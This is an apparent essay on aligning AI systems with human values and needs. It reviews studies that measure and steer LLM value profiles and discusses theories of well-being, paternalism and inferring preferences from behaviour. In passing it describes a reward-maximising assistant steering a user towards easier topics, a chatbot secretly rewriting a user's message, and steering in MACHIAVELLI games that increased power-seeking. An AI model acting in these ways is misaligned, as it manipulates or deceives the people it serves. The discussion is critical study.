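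Backgrounds describing social norms also significantly changed a model's scores on eight of the ten values, and those describing hierarchy changed six. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most easily, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly moved. When models reasoned step by step before answering, they became 10 to 14% less responsive to most backgrounds but 13% more responsive to those describing risk. A model's profile is therefore an average over a chosen set of situations, and a different set could produce a different profile.

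### Steering a model towards a profile

The simplest way to change a model's values is to describe the desired ones in the prompt. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) also tried to control the strength of a value. They told models to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given thing, then measured how strongly the replies expressed that value.

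When several models rated the same text for a value on a scale from −10 to 10, the score changed sign between models in 48% of cases. Ranking texts against one another reduced this to 29%. Kim and colleagues therefore had a judge model rank each reply among five texts of known strength, repeated this three times, and fitted a score to the rankings. For a pair of texts, the formula is the one developers use for reward models, with the value's strength in place of the reward score. The researchers fitted the scores for each value separately, so a 5 for security and a 5 for benevolence don't represent the same strength. This is a real limitation, because a priority in Schwartz's sense is a comparison between values.

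Kim and colleagues tested ten models on 500 prompts. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted their expressed values little, especially when the prompt told them to reject benevolence or universalism, while Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two others shifted theirs a lot in both directions. Among the values, conformity barely changed, hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower, and security mostly fell because the models already expressed it strongly. Whether such resistance is a fault depends on the use, since a novelist may want a convincing character who despises kindness, but hardly anyone would want that from a companion chatbot.

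The same team built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the data in OpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions, and used them to predict each group's most common answers. Average accuracy reached 56 to 59%, 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points higher than with prompts that only named the group. The gains were uneven, with Phi-4 improving from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups and GLM-4 falling from 62.5% to 58.7% for regional ones. Steering by profile still needs to improve if it is to help one model serve people with differing values.

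Some values may take more than a prompt to change. Zhang and colleagues propose diagnosing each value and choosing the least demanding method that will shift it, starting with a prompt, then step-by-step reasoning, then fine-tuning (brief extra training on new examples), and finally retraining from scratch. On new data, their diagnosis for two small models was correct in 14 of 20 cases. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, so always predicting that a prompt would be enough would have been more accurate.

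Fine-tuning can also change values by accident. In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on mathematics, medicine and law and found that their values shifted, although the material looked neutral. They suggest leaving the main model alone and changing its answers afterwards. One program estimates the value vector of an answer, and another calculates how far to move that vector based on the user's instruction. A third model then rewrites the answer to bring it closer to the new vector. It was trained with rewards for approaching that vector and for preserving the facts. For the lonely woman, such a system could keep the practical suggestions but say more about her friends' feelings.

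Training the model as a rewriter raised its score modestly, from 0.67 to 0.71, on a measure of direction where 1 is a perfect match. Gemini 3 Pro came slightly closer to the target values, at about 0.75, but lost much more of the original meaning.

### What else changes when one value changes

If values hang together as Schwartz's circle suggests, changing one should move others. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, set out to measure this. They showed models a situation and an action that expressed or went against some value, and asked for a judgement on a five-point scale before and after steering. For each situation they calculated how much the model's score on each of the ten values had shifted. They then correlated these shifts. If benevolence rises in the same situations in which power falls, for instance, the two have a negative correlation. The "tax" combines the correlations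 R between all pairs of values into one number:

tax = √(Σ R²) / √10

They found that similar gains can come with different taxes. With four examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved 0.11 in the intended direction on power with a tax of 0.09, while GPT-4o-mini moved 0.09 with a tax of 0.13. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values that moved most closely with other values.

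These side effects look small on average. The reported taxes under prompting range from 0.09 to 0.15, which is possible only if the sum leaves out each value's perfect correlation with itself. If so, a tax of 0.11 implies a typical correlation of about 0.04 between the shifts in two different values. Stronger correlations between particular values could still matter, and a developer would have to check those pairs individually.

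Chen and Shen count every linked shift as a drawback, whether or not it is welcome. Someone who wants a model to simulate a person should expect such links, since a person who comes to care more about benevolence will probably care less about power. The same links are a fault for a developer who wants a tutoring program to be more careful about safety but otherwise unchanged.

The training method also matters, but the evidence on it is muddled. Chen and Shen tried to suppress power in a small Qwen model with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and with direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. They write that supervised fine-tuning achieved a higher gain with a modest rise in the tax. Their figures for six points during training contradict this. Supervised fine-tuning gained at most 0.029, and at four of the six points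 the model had moved in the wrong direction. Preference optimisation reached 0.125, at a somewhat higher tax.

A more serious problem appears when a prompt sets several values at once. When Kim and colleagues gave models five targets, with one value at the highest setting, two slightly positive and two negative, the highest value largely determined the result. Strong support for universalism usually outweighed an instruction to reject benevolence, and it could lower conformity even when the prompt asked for slightly more of it. Yet Yehudai and colleagues cite research in which up to 53% of people had no single dominant value. A model steered towards the lonely woman's full profile might serve only her highest value.

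### Whether stated values predict behaviour

A model's questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to its behavior, just as a person can praise honesty and still lie. Researchers call this mismatch the value–action gap.

Yehudai and colleagues told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, tradition or one of the other values, and asked them over five million questions. The links between values resembled those found in people, with similarity scores between 71 and 88 out of 100. The links between values and behaviour also correlated with human data, at about 0.59 on average. But "behaviour" here mostly meant answers to more questionnaires, on subjects such as charitable giving, helping others and everyday habits. A model could therefore do well by reproducing what people who value power tend to say about themselves, without seeking power in any other task.

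In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used survey answers as training data. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and recorded how three small open models rated them from 1 to 6. For each value in turn, they fine-tuned each model on its own ratings, with the ratings for that value changed to 1. On statements not used in training, ratings for the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings for the other nine changed by 0.2 to 0.6.

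They then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one, a woman who has just got out of debt refuses a friend a large loan. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame her. Across seven values, the weighted probability of the expected verdict rose by 5% for Falcon3, 11% for Llama 3.1 and 19% for Qwen3. GPT-4o had labeled each post with a value and an expected verdict, and two people who checked 290 of these labels found them generally reasonable.

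Conformity was the exception, because the models' ratings of it fell as intended but their verdicts moved slightly the wrong way in all three cases. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording was responsible, since most of the conformity statements were about following rules or holding back. When they rewrote the statements to describe actions, the verdicts moved in the expected direction. Rewriting the self-direction, benevolence and universalism statements in terms of restraint weakened the effect for all three models, and reversed it for Qwen3 on universalism, from +15% to −12%. Two sets of statements about the same value can therefore produce similar survey answers and opposite behaviour, which makes it harder to treat a questionnaire score as a measure of the value itself.

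Results in text-based games were also mixed. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of games that records both points scored and harm done, models trained to care less about achievement scored fewer points, but training them to care less about power had no consistent effect. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with power in the same games from changing a model's internal activity directly. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and violations of the games' ethical standards, and steering towards benevolence reduced both.

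So changes in measured values sometimes carry over to other tasks. In these tests, though, models chose from a short list of verdicts or moves, and Nie and colleagues leave open-ended advice to future work. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot will respond to the lonely woman would do better to collect its replies to many similar requests than to rely on its value profile.

Someone must then decide which values those replies express, and language models do this unreliably. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, asked 20 models to name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts. The models agreed with the reference label 68% of the time, and about half of their errors fell on a neighbouring value. They labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, mistaking a demand for equal treatment for kindness. Pairs of human annotators chose the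 same value for only 62% of the texts, so some of the models' errors probably come from unclear boundaries between the categories.

### Prompted and built-in values inside a model

A model can express benevolence because it learned that tendency in training or because it was prompted to. If the two worked the same way inside the model, researchers could study one and draw conclusions about the other. Han and colleagues tested whether they do, mainly on three small models.

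As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Han and colleagues collected answers to 26,334 real user queries, once without a value prompt and once with one. For each condition, they averaged the activations over answers that expressed a value and subtracted the average over answers that did not:

direction = mean(activations, value expressed) − mean(activations, value not expressed)

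This gave a built-in direction and a prompted direction for each value. Adding either to the activations of a Qwen model made it endorse the value more. Averaged over five languages, the built-in direction raised its answers to Schwartz's questionnaire by 1.7 points on the six-point scale, and the prompted direction raised them by 2.2.

The two directions overlapped only partly. When the researchers removed from each direction the part it shared with the other, the effect of the built-in direction fell to 0.5 points, while the prompted direction still had an effect of 1.6 points. The shared part seems to carry the meaning of the values. On a map, the shared directions for the ten values formed groups that broadly matched Schwartz's circle, although nobody had given the program the circle as input.

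The rest of the prompted direction had more to do with following the prompt. It was similar across all ten values, and adding it also made models better at following an unrelated translation instruction. Prompted answers relied on obvious words, such as "achievement" and "goals" for achievement, while built-in values produced more varied language. A model's profile under a value prompt therefore partly reflects how well it follows instructions, and is uncertain evidence of how it will treat users without such a prompt.

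### Choosing the target

Even with better measurement, a developer would still have to decide what score to aim for on each of the ten values. Zhang and colleagues use the human average as a reference point, but people give some weight to power, and an AI system should not necessarily give it the same weight. Matching each user's priorities avoids imposing an average on everyone, but if the lonely woman puts pleasure first, a system that copied her priorities might help her cancel every invitation. A developer could instead set benevolence high for all users, but would have to justify that choice through ethics or some agreement among the people affected, because Schwartz's theory is neutral between a person who puts power first and one who puts universalism first.

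## Whether what motivates people shows what is good for them

Anyone who wants a theory of motivation to settle what AI systems should aim for needs an argument that runs from psychology to ethics. A simple version has four steps:

1. People everywhere share certain motivations.
2. Satisfying those motivations makes people's lives go better.
3. AI systems should make people's lives go better.
4. So developers should align AI systems with those motivations.

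Psychologists have tested the claim that people share motivations, with fairly good results for autonomy, competence and relatedness taken together. But no survey could confirm that AI systems should make lives go better, because that is a moral claim. People can also reject it. OpenAI, for example, does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative.

Whether satisfying people's motivations makes their lives better is partly an empirical question and partly a moral one. Tay and Diener found that people who felt loved and respected had more enjoyable days, but a larger sample would not show whether enjoyable days make a life go well.

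Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies to AI the gap between "is" and "ought", which is usually traced to David Hume. Studying what people already do or believe cannot by itself show what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. Facts still matter on this view. If friendship is good for people, a developer should want to know how friendships form and fail. But an argument about what AI systems should do also needs a moral premise, and somebody has to defend it.

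### Motives that make bad targets

Some widespread motives would make awkward guides for AI. Power, which Glasser's choice theory lists as a need, is one of them.

Revenge is even harder to defend. Suppose a man loses his job because a colleague lied about him, and he asks a chatbot to help him wreck her marriage. Revenge may leave him as bitter as before, in which case satisfying a strong motive has not improved his life. Or he may enjoy it for years, which would improve his life in at least one respect, but the chatbot should still refuse because the colleague's life matters too. Gabriel notes that people sometimes want to harm others or see them fail painfully, so a system that simply satisfied preferences would satisfy these as well.

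Status is hard to provide for everyone because it is relative. If ten colleagues all want to be the most admired person in the office, a system that helps each of them can satisfy at most one. All ten can have respect, though, and the Gallup polls linked respectful treatment to well-being. People may work hard because they want rank or because they want respect, and a developer who records both motives as a need for "esteem" can't tell which people want something that everyone can have.

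People approve of favouring one's own group in some cases and condemn it in others. A mother who spends her savings on her own child's education is doing what most people expect of her, while an official who gives his nephew a public job is corrupt. Both act out of the concern for relatives that GATO's "spheres of caring" describe. Neither the strength of that motive nor its universality can explain why only the official is in the wrong.

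A defender of the argument could reply that only needs, not all motives, show what is good for people. Revenge probably fails Martela's criteria for a basic need, since many people who forgo it do well. But which motives meet the criteria depends on what psychologists find. If they found that people in every country became depressed unless they could dominate somebody, dominance would meet the criteria, yet few people would want an AI system to find them someone to dominate. Restricting the argument to needs excludes many bad motives but doesn't explain why they are bad.

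### What theories of well-being take from psychology

The meaning of "better" in this argument depends on a theory of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that philosophers usually distinguish hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. A motivation model would be used differently under each.

For hedonists, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. They need psychology only to predict what people will enjoy. They would care about Tay and Diener's results on good and bad feelings, but they would see no value in meeting a need if doing so helped people function better without ever making them feel better. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasure by its intensity and duration. Suppose a human has 100 units of pleasure a year for eighty years, or 8,000 in total, and an oyster has 0.1 a year. By Bentham's measure, an oyster that lived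 for more than 80,000 years would have the better life, though many people would refuse to swap lives with it.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a more serious objection. The machine would give someone any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, without her ever knowing they were unreal. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. A chatbot that makes the lonely woman feel understood, if nothing in it understands her, is a mild version of the same case. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure from friendship when they value it for its own sake, which would explain why the machine seems repellent even if pleasure is all that matters. The case against hedonism is not conclusive, but a developer who measures success only by users' moods is in effect assuming that hedonism is true.

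Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well when they get what they want. Economists favoured this approach because choices are easier to observe than feelings. The approach uses a motivation model to identify what people want and treats needs as means to getting it. Chen and her co-authors found that the importance people gave to a need did not change how much they benefited from having it met. A desire theorist would have to explain the benefit to people who gave the need little importance by pointing to something else they wanted, such as not being depressed.

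Derek Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, which is always easy to satisfy because the drug is free and never runs out. Taking it would add 365 satisfied desires a year. Almost anyone would say this makes life worse, except a theorist who measures well-being simply by adding up satisfied desires. A companion app that made people want to open it every morning could add satisfied desires in the same way.

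Desire theorists can respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, since most people would prefer not to become addicts. This does not address the case of an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what working as a cook or a gardener would be like. So some theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. A test of this version is John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be best for her. Others conclude that people want things because they think those things are good, and that wanting something does not make it good.

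Objective-list theorists say that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Their lists closely resemble lists of psychological needs, but the theorists decide what to include by reflecting on cases, and a motivation model can only suggest candidates. Perfectionists, who hold that a good life develops human nature, rely more on psychology. They still have to say which parts of human nature deserve developing, since the desire for revenge is presumably as natural as curiosity.

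Critics find such lists élitist, because whatever is on the list counts as good for people regardless of their own view. A hybrid theory partly avoids this objection by counting friendship as a benefit only if the person also enjoys or wants it. A chatbot that followed this theory would treat the lonely woman's own response to her friends as part of the evidence about what is good for her.

### Needs defined by harm

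David Wiggins and others think the word "need" already closes much of the gap between "is" and "ought". Their opponents, such as Brian Barry, hold that people always need things for some purpose. One person needs a hat to avoid sunburn and an arsonist needs a match to start a fire, and only the purpose shows whether anyone should help. On this view, a list of needs carries no moral weight of its own. Wiggins replied that some needs, such as a baby's need for a clean nappy, have their purpose built in, because people must meet them to avoid harm.

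Needs of this kind can connect facts to reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*. If a man with a migraine needs a painkiller, that fact gives people a reason to offer him one. The connection holds only while the need is unmet. Everyone needs sleep, but nobody has a reason to find a bed for someone who has just slept for nine hours. A list of universal needs therefore can't show an AI system which of a particular user's needs are currently unmet.

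Wiggins gave most moral weight to "vital" needs, where going without is seriously harmful, the person can't adjust to it, and hardly anything else would do instead. The lonely woman's need for company probably qualifies, but her need for this particular dinner does not, since lunch on Sunday might do just as well. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, considers Wiggins's analysis inadequate and proposes that someone needs a thing when the quality of her life depends on it in a certain way. This proposal still depends on a theory of well-being to define quality of life.

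Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to avoid a full theory of the good life. In their 1991 book, *A Theory of Human Need*, they defined serious harm as being fundamentally disabled in pursuing one's own vision of the good, whatever that vision is. As Gough explains in *Lists and thresholds*, a monk, a trader and a revolutionary all need a living body and a mind able to deliberate and choose. The two basic needs are therefore physical health and autonomy. Autonomy here means the mental ability and opportunity to make informed choices, which is not quite the feeling of willingness that self-determination theorists measure. Close relationships are among the "intermediate" needs that support the basic ones.

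This gives everyone a reason to care about their own health and autonomy. Gough describes a further argument to show that other people must help. Social groups impose duties on their members. It makes no sense to expect people to do what they can't, so a group must ensure that its members have what they need to carry out their duties. In a large society those members include strangers, which is why Doyal and Gough defend a welfare state.

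The argument is good, but it starts from duties, so it doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is". It also gives no claim to people from whom nobody expects anything, such as someone with severe dementia. A simpler moral premise, that serious harm is bad and people have some reason to prevent it, covers them too. Few people would reject this premise, and a developer who relies on it doesn't have to settle whether hedonists are right.

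That premise is too modest to support strong conclusions, however. It gives an AI system a reason to help a user out of severe isolation, but does not generally justify trying to perfect her life. Soper, reviewing Doyal and Gough's *A Theory of Human Need* under the same title, objected that needs abstract enough for everyone to accept give little help in making policy. Doyal and Gough answer with a detailed list of intermediate needs, from clean water to economic security, and ways of measuring them. But a more detailed list gives people in different societies more to dispute.

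Needs have one practical advantage over desires. *Climate change and sustainable welfare*, which extends Gough's theory, contrasts needs, which people can satisfy, with wants, which have no limit. A chatbot that served the woman's need for company should stop talking once that need was met.

### The capability approach

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum start from moral claims rather than deriving them from psychology. They ask what people are able to do and be. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve it. Someone who is fasting and someone in a famine may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could eat more. Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in *The Capability Approach*, identify two moral claims behind the approach: that the freedom to achieve well-being matters most, and that well-being should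 be understood in terms of capabilities and functionings.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that she thinks a life worthy of human dignity requires. Two of them, practical reason and affiliation with others, organise the rest, and a surplus of one capability can't make up for the lack of another. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) quotes her description of the capability approach as "evaluative and ethical from the start". She therefore avoids the error of deriving morality from human nature, but she still has to persuade people who start from another idea of dignity. She revised the list after discussions with women's groups in India and elsewhere, and hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can endorse it for their own reasons.

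The lonely woman has the capability for friendship tonight, since her friends have invited her. A system designed around capabilities would not treat staying at home as a failure, because she has used her freedom. But invitations tend to stop if someone keeps refusing them. After six months of excuses she might have no one left to ring, and the chatbot that wrote them would have helped remove that option. A capability-based system should therefore give more weight to the pattern of refusals than to any single evening.

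One weakness of capabilities, compared with needs, is that many are trivial. For example, nobody has a duty to give others the option of buying a sports car. Sen introduced basic capabilities to pick out the important ones, and identifying them takes much the same work as identifying basic needs. Freedom of choice can also be irrelevant. Engineers who bring clean water to a village have no reason to keep the polluted well open just to give the villagers a choice.

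### Someone who has come to want little

The case for looking beyond preferences is strongest when people have adjusted their wishes to bad circumstances, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. Sen, as quoted by Gabriel, observed that a person with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone who grew up with more.

Suppose a sixty-year-old hotel porter left school at nine to earn money for his family. He has a voice assistant read him his letters. When it offers to teach him to read, he says that reading is for other people and that he is happy as he is.

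If a man who cannot read tells an AI assistant that he is happy and doesn't want to learn, a hedonist who believes him will see little wrong, unless reading would give him even more pleasure. A theorist who judges well-being by present desires will see nothing wrong. One who judges it by informed desires has to ask what the man would want if he knew what reading was like, which neither he nor the assistant knows. David Miller defines needs by what a minimally decent life requires in a given society, and treats literacy as a need in any technologically advanced one. Nussbaum would say that the man lacks a capability, because nobody ever gave him a real choice about learning to read.

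Psychological questionnaires might also miss his situation. He could rate himself as highly capable and free because he is comparing his life with what he has learned to expect. Most of the evidence for universal needs comes from ratings like these, so a motivation model that measures needs by self-report can reproduce the adaptation its supporters hope to correct. Doyal and Gough's more external measures, such as access to education, are less prone to this problem.

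But wanting little is not always a sign of deprivation. A retired surgeon who gives up reading for gardening has also narrowed her wishes, yet she doesn't seem to need help, because she knows what she gave up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that preferences which change through adaptation are no more informed than the old ones, and that it is hard to say in general which changes are legitimate. Without settling that question, the porter's assistant could offer him ten minutes with a short letter from his daughter and make it easy to stop. If he tried it and still said no, his refusal would deserve much more weight.

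### Gabriel's six targets

Needs are one of several things that a system could serve. Gabriel compares six alignment targets, mostly for the case of one person and one AI system:

| Target | What the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | It may take them too literally, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched should turn to gold |
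| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | People can intend harmful or misinformed things |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | People make choices that harm themselves, want to harm others, or have adapted to deprivation |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to do harm |
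| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | It leaves out rights, justice and the claims of others |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Somebody must choose whose values count |

Aligning an AI system with people's needs is a form of aligning it with their interests, an option Gabriel sees much in favour of. Most people accept that health, security, education and social relationships are part of a good life, so disagreement about well-being is narrower than disagreement about what it is rational to want. Such a system also wouldn't help users harm themselves.

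Gabriel adds that a system that responds to the interests of people in a group is less likely to harm other people. That is true only if the system counts everyone's interests. An assistant that served only one man's needs might help him steal if he were poor enough and unlikely to be caught. Gabriel uses theft to show that something can be in a person's interest without being permissible, and makes the same point about a society that punishes an innocent person to prevent a riot. Aligning AI with human interests also leaves open whether animals and future generations count.

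For these reasons Gabriel favours the last target, in the form of principles that combine several of the others. One example is Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. A system could follow its user's instructions within that limit and use an account of needs to judge what counts as harm. This seems a better role for a motivation model than supplying the whole target, though people who disagree would still need a fair process for choosing the principles.

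### The case against preferences as the target

Most developers work with preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that most of the alignment papers it sampled used utility maximisation, which represents what people want as a single quantity to increase. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this as a general target.

They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not basic. In their model, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs the results against one another where she can, and then decides. The lonely woman might judge an evening out by loyalty, rest and honesty, but her preference for staying in shows only the outcome. If her friend turned out to be ill and asking for help, her loyalty would probably change the decision, and a system that had stored only the preference would not predict the change.

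Sometimes people can't weigh their values against one another at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. A single score can't represent this. With scores, either one option is higher or the two are equal:

U(A) > U(B), U(A) < U(B), or U(A) = U(B)

If two options were equally good, adding £50 to one should settle the choice in its favour. But £50 would hardly settle the choice for someone torn between freedom and security, so those options are not equally good. A standard reward model would still give them equal scores if raters split evenly, and could not distinguish an unresolved dilemma from a choice that nobody cared about. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites experiments on choice under uncertainty in which about half of the participants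 made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

Preferences also change over time and depend on other people, which matters most for an assistant that someone uses for years. Suppose a system tries to maximise its total reward over many conversations, and earns 0.9 for small talk but only 0.6 for helping with grief. It would earn more by steering its user towards small talk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this an incentive to manipulate the context, and show that it remains even when the reward depends on the context.

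Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as planning a journey, where people readily trade time against comfort. They also argue that what developers do with RLHF already differs from how they describe it. Raters judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so they are applying standards for a certain kind of work rather than saying what would make their own lives go best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user values, help with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, let a person's values take priority over an immediate request, and refuse to harm others.

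The objections to treating preferences as basic are convincing, but they don't establish that needs should replace them. Ideally, an assistant attends to the values its user actually holds, which may differ from those on any universal list. It is harder to say what the assistant should do when those values conflict with the user's request, because putting the values first means acting on its own judgement of what the user really cares about.

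### When a system may act against someone's wishes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with people against their will on the grounds that it will make them better off. A theory of needs encourages paternalism because, by definition, people can need something without wanting it.

An account of what is good for people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to impose it on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could hold a very demanding view of well-being and still oppose all paternalism. Such a view can also count autonomy as a good, in which case overriding a person's choice harms her in one way even if it benefits her in another. Nussbaum argues that anyone who objects to paternalism already accepts at least one universal value, the opportunity to think and choose for oneself. According to Gough, she also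 concludes that public authorities may sometimes have to override people's immediate preferences to protect that opportunity.

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes two objections to paternalism, both of which go back to John Stuart Mill. The first is practical, that a policy of allowing paternalism may do more harm than good in the long run. The second is that paternalism violates people's right of autonomy, whatever the consequences. According to Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, the practical argument supports only a presumption against interference, and even the argument from free choice allows some kinds of interference.

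A rough calculation shows how the practical argument works. Let p be the chance that a system is right about what a user needs. If it overrides her and is right, she gains G. If it is wrong, she loses L. Either way she bears a cost C, because someone else has decided for her. Overriding benefits her on average only if:

p × G > (1 − p) × L + C

With G and L both at 1 and C at 0.2, the system must be right more than 60% of the time. If the gain is 10, because she is about to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, an 11% chance of being right is enough. This difference explains why emergencies seem different from lonely evenings. The numbers are invented, however, and people who regard autonomy as a right would reject the calculation, since they don't think a large enough benefit makes interference acceptable.

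Many opponents of paternalism accept the "soft" kind, which Arneson defines as restricting only actions that a person has not chosen in a substantially voluntary way. A user who asks how to take ten grams of a drug when she means ten milligrams has not chosen an overdose, so a chatbot that checks the dose with her is serving her wishes. Someone in a manic episode who wants help giving away his savings tonight is another plausible case for delay. A patient who understands her illness and refuses further treatment is not such a case, even though every list of basic needs includes health.

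How a chatbot tries to influence someone matters as much as why. It can ask the lonely woman whether she would rather postpone than cancel, and she can ignore the question. If it declined to write the excuse, it would be using its position to pressure her, although she could still write one herself. If it secretly wrote her friends a warmer message that left the evening open, it would be deceiving her. Her choice seems voluntary and one missed dinner does little lasting harm, so only asking the question seems justified.

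Strict obedience is not obviously better. *Position*, which argues for training language models to serve long-term well-being, criticises assistants that equate autonomy with following prompts. It cites research linking self-focused attention to depression and anxiety, and concern for others to higher well-being. It also warns that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance. A system that nagged the woman to see her friends could make her less likely to do so.

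Even people who reject preferences as an account of well-being have a good reason to consider them, because they protect a person from other people's theories about her. James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment, which they need for their health, and a library extension, which they merely want. They choose the library. It would be odd for an outsider to insist on the equipment, because the scholars have to live with the result. Needs theorists can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that the people concerned should help decide what they need and how to meet it. This reply is sound, but it again gives a lot of weight to those people's own judgement.

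AI makes this protection more important. Millions of people use the same model, so one mistaken assumption about needs could affect all of them in the same way. The evidence on needs also predicts individual well-being poorly, and a company might benefit from concluding that people need its product. A claim about what someone needs is hard for her to refute, especially if the system treats her disagreement as a sign that she doesn't understand herself, while a plain refusal is much easier to recognise.

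Preferences are a weaker safeguard when the system has helped to shape them, or when someone like the porter has never had an alternative. This suggests that an account of needs could guide what a system asks about and offers, while the user's stated wishes decide what it does, unless her choice is involuntary or would harm someone else. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system that infers users' motivations, similarly suggests that people edit what the system proposes before it acts. It also warns that AI systems often phrase their outputs too authoritatively, which hides the subjective judgements behind them. If the chatbot never tells the lonely woman what it has concluded about her, she cannot reject that conclusion, even if she can reject its suggestion that she ring a friend.

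## Inferring needs from what people do

To serve the lonely woman's needs, a chatbot must infer them mostly from what she asks for, which suggestions she takes up and how long she stays, because she has never filled in a questionnaire for it. Economists and computer scientists have tried to work out what people want from their behaviour. Their methods need an assumption about how good people are at getting what they want, and behaviour alone can't show whether that assumption is true.

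### From choices to a reward function

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference and associated with Paul Samuelson. If someone could afford either tea or coffee and bought tea, they infer that she preferred tea. This approach doesn't rely on what people say about themselves, but it does assume that people choose what they want most. Lehman (2023) points out in *Machine Love* that this assumption makes addiction impossible by definition, because whatever an addict does counts as what he wanted.

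Inverse reinforcement learning applies a similar idea to whole courses of action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm finds behaviour that earns a high total score. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A robot that watched a woman make coffee at eight every morning might infer that she values coffee at that time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that telling the robot about this preference would be much easier for her than making coffee several days in a row.

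Most versions allow for some mistakes. They assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, and that slips become rarer as the gap in value grows:

chance of choosing an action ∝ e^(value of the action)

With only two options, this is the formula developers use to train reward models, so they are making the same assumption about their raters.

Suppose that on 29 nights out of 30, a man scrolls through a video feed for two hours instead of going to bed, and is tired at work the next day. According to the formula, the feed is worth about 3.4 points more to him than sleep. But if he is making the same mistake each time, the method will record it as a strong preference, because the formula assumes that mistakes are random.

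Some other gaps in the evidence are easier to fill. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of ambiguity. One is harmless because it doesn't affect which action is best, as when every reward is doubled. The other comes from seeing a person in too few situations. Someone who always takes the bus may like buses or may not have a car, and lending him a car would show which. Amin and Singh show that a small number of well-chosen situations can remove this second kind of ambiguity if the person always acts in the best way for his own goals, which the man with the feed may not do.

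### Why opposite explanations fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn about someone without assuming anything about how rational he is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains what he wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all his skills, habits and biases. The result is a policy π, a complete account of what he would do in every situation:

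p(R) = π

An observer has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R from the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing. Even then, the observer can't rule out any reward function, because for every R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π, and that pair fits the behaviour exactly.

Opposite wants fit too. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that first reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as p would. Reversing the rewards as well cancels this out:

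(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If p always finds the best action, −p always finds the worst. The man may love his feed and pursue it perfectly, or hate it and fail to avoid it every single night. At least four explanations predict the same two hours of scrolling, and they call for very different kinds of help:

| How he plans | What he wants | What a system serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | The feed more than sleep | Show him more videos |
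| Perfectly wrongly | Sleep more than the feed | Keep him off the feed |
| Without regard to any reward | Nothing | Nothing in particular |
| Well by day, impulsively at night | Sleep more than the feed | Help him stop when he meant to |

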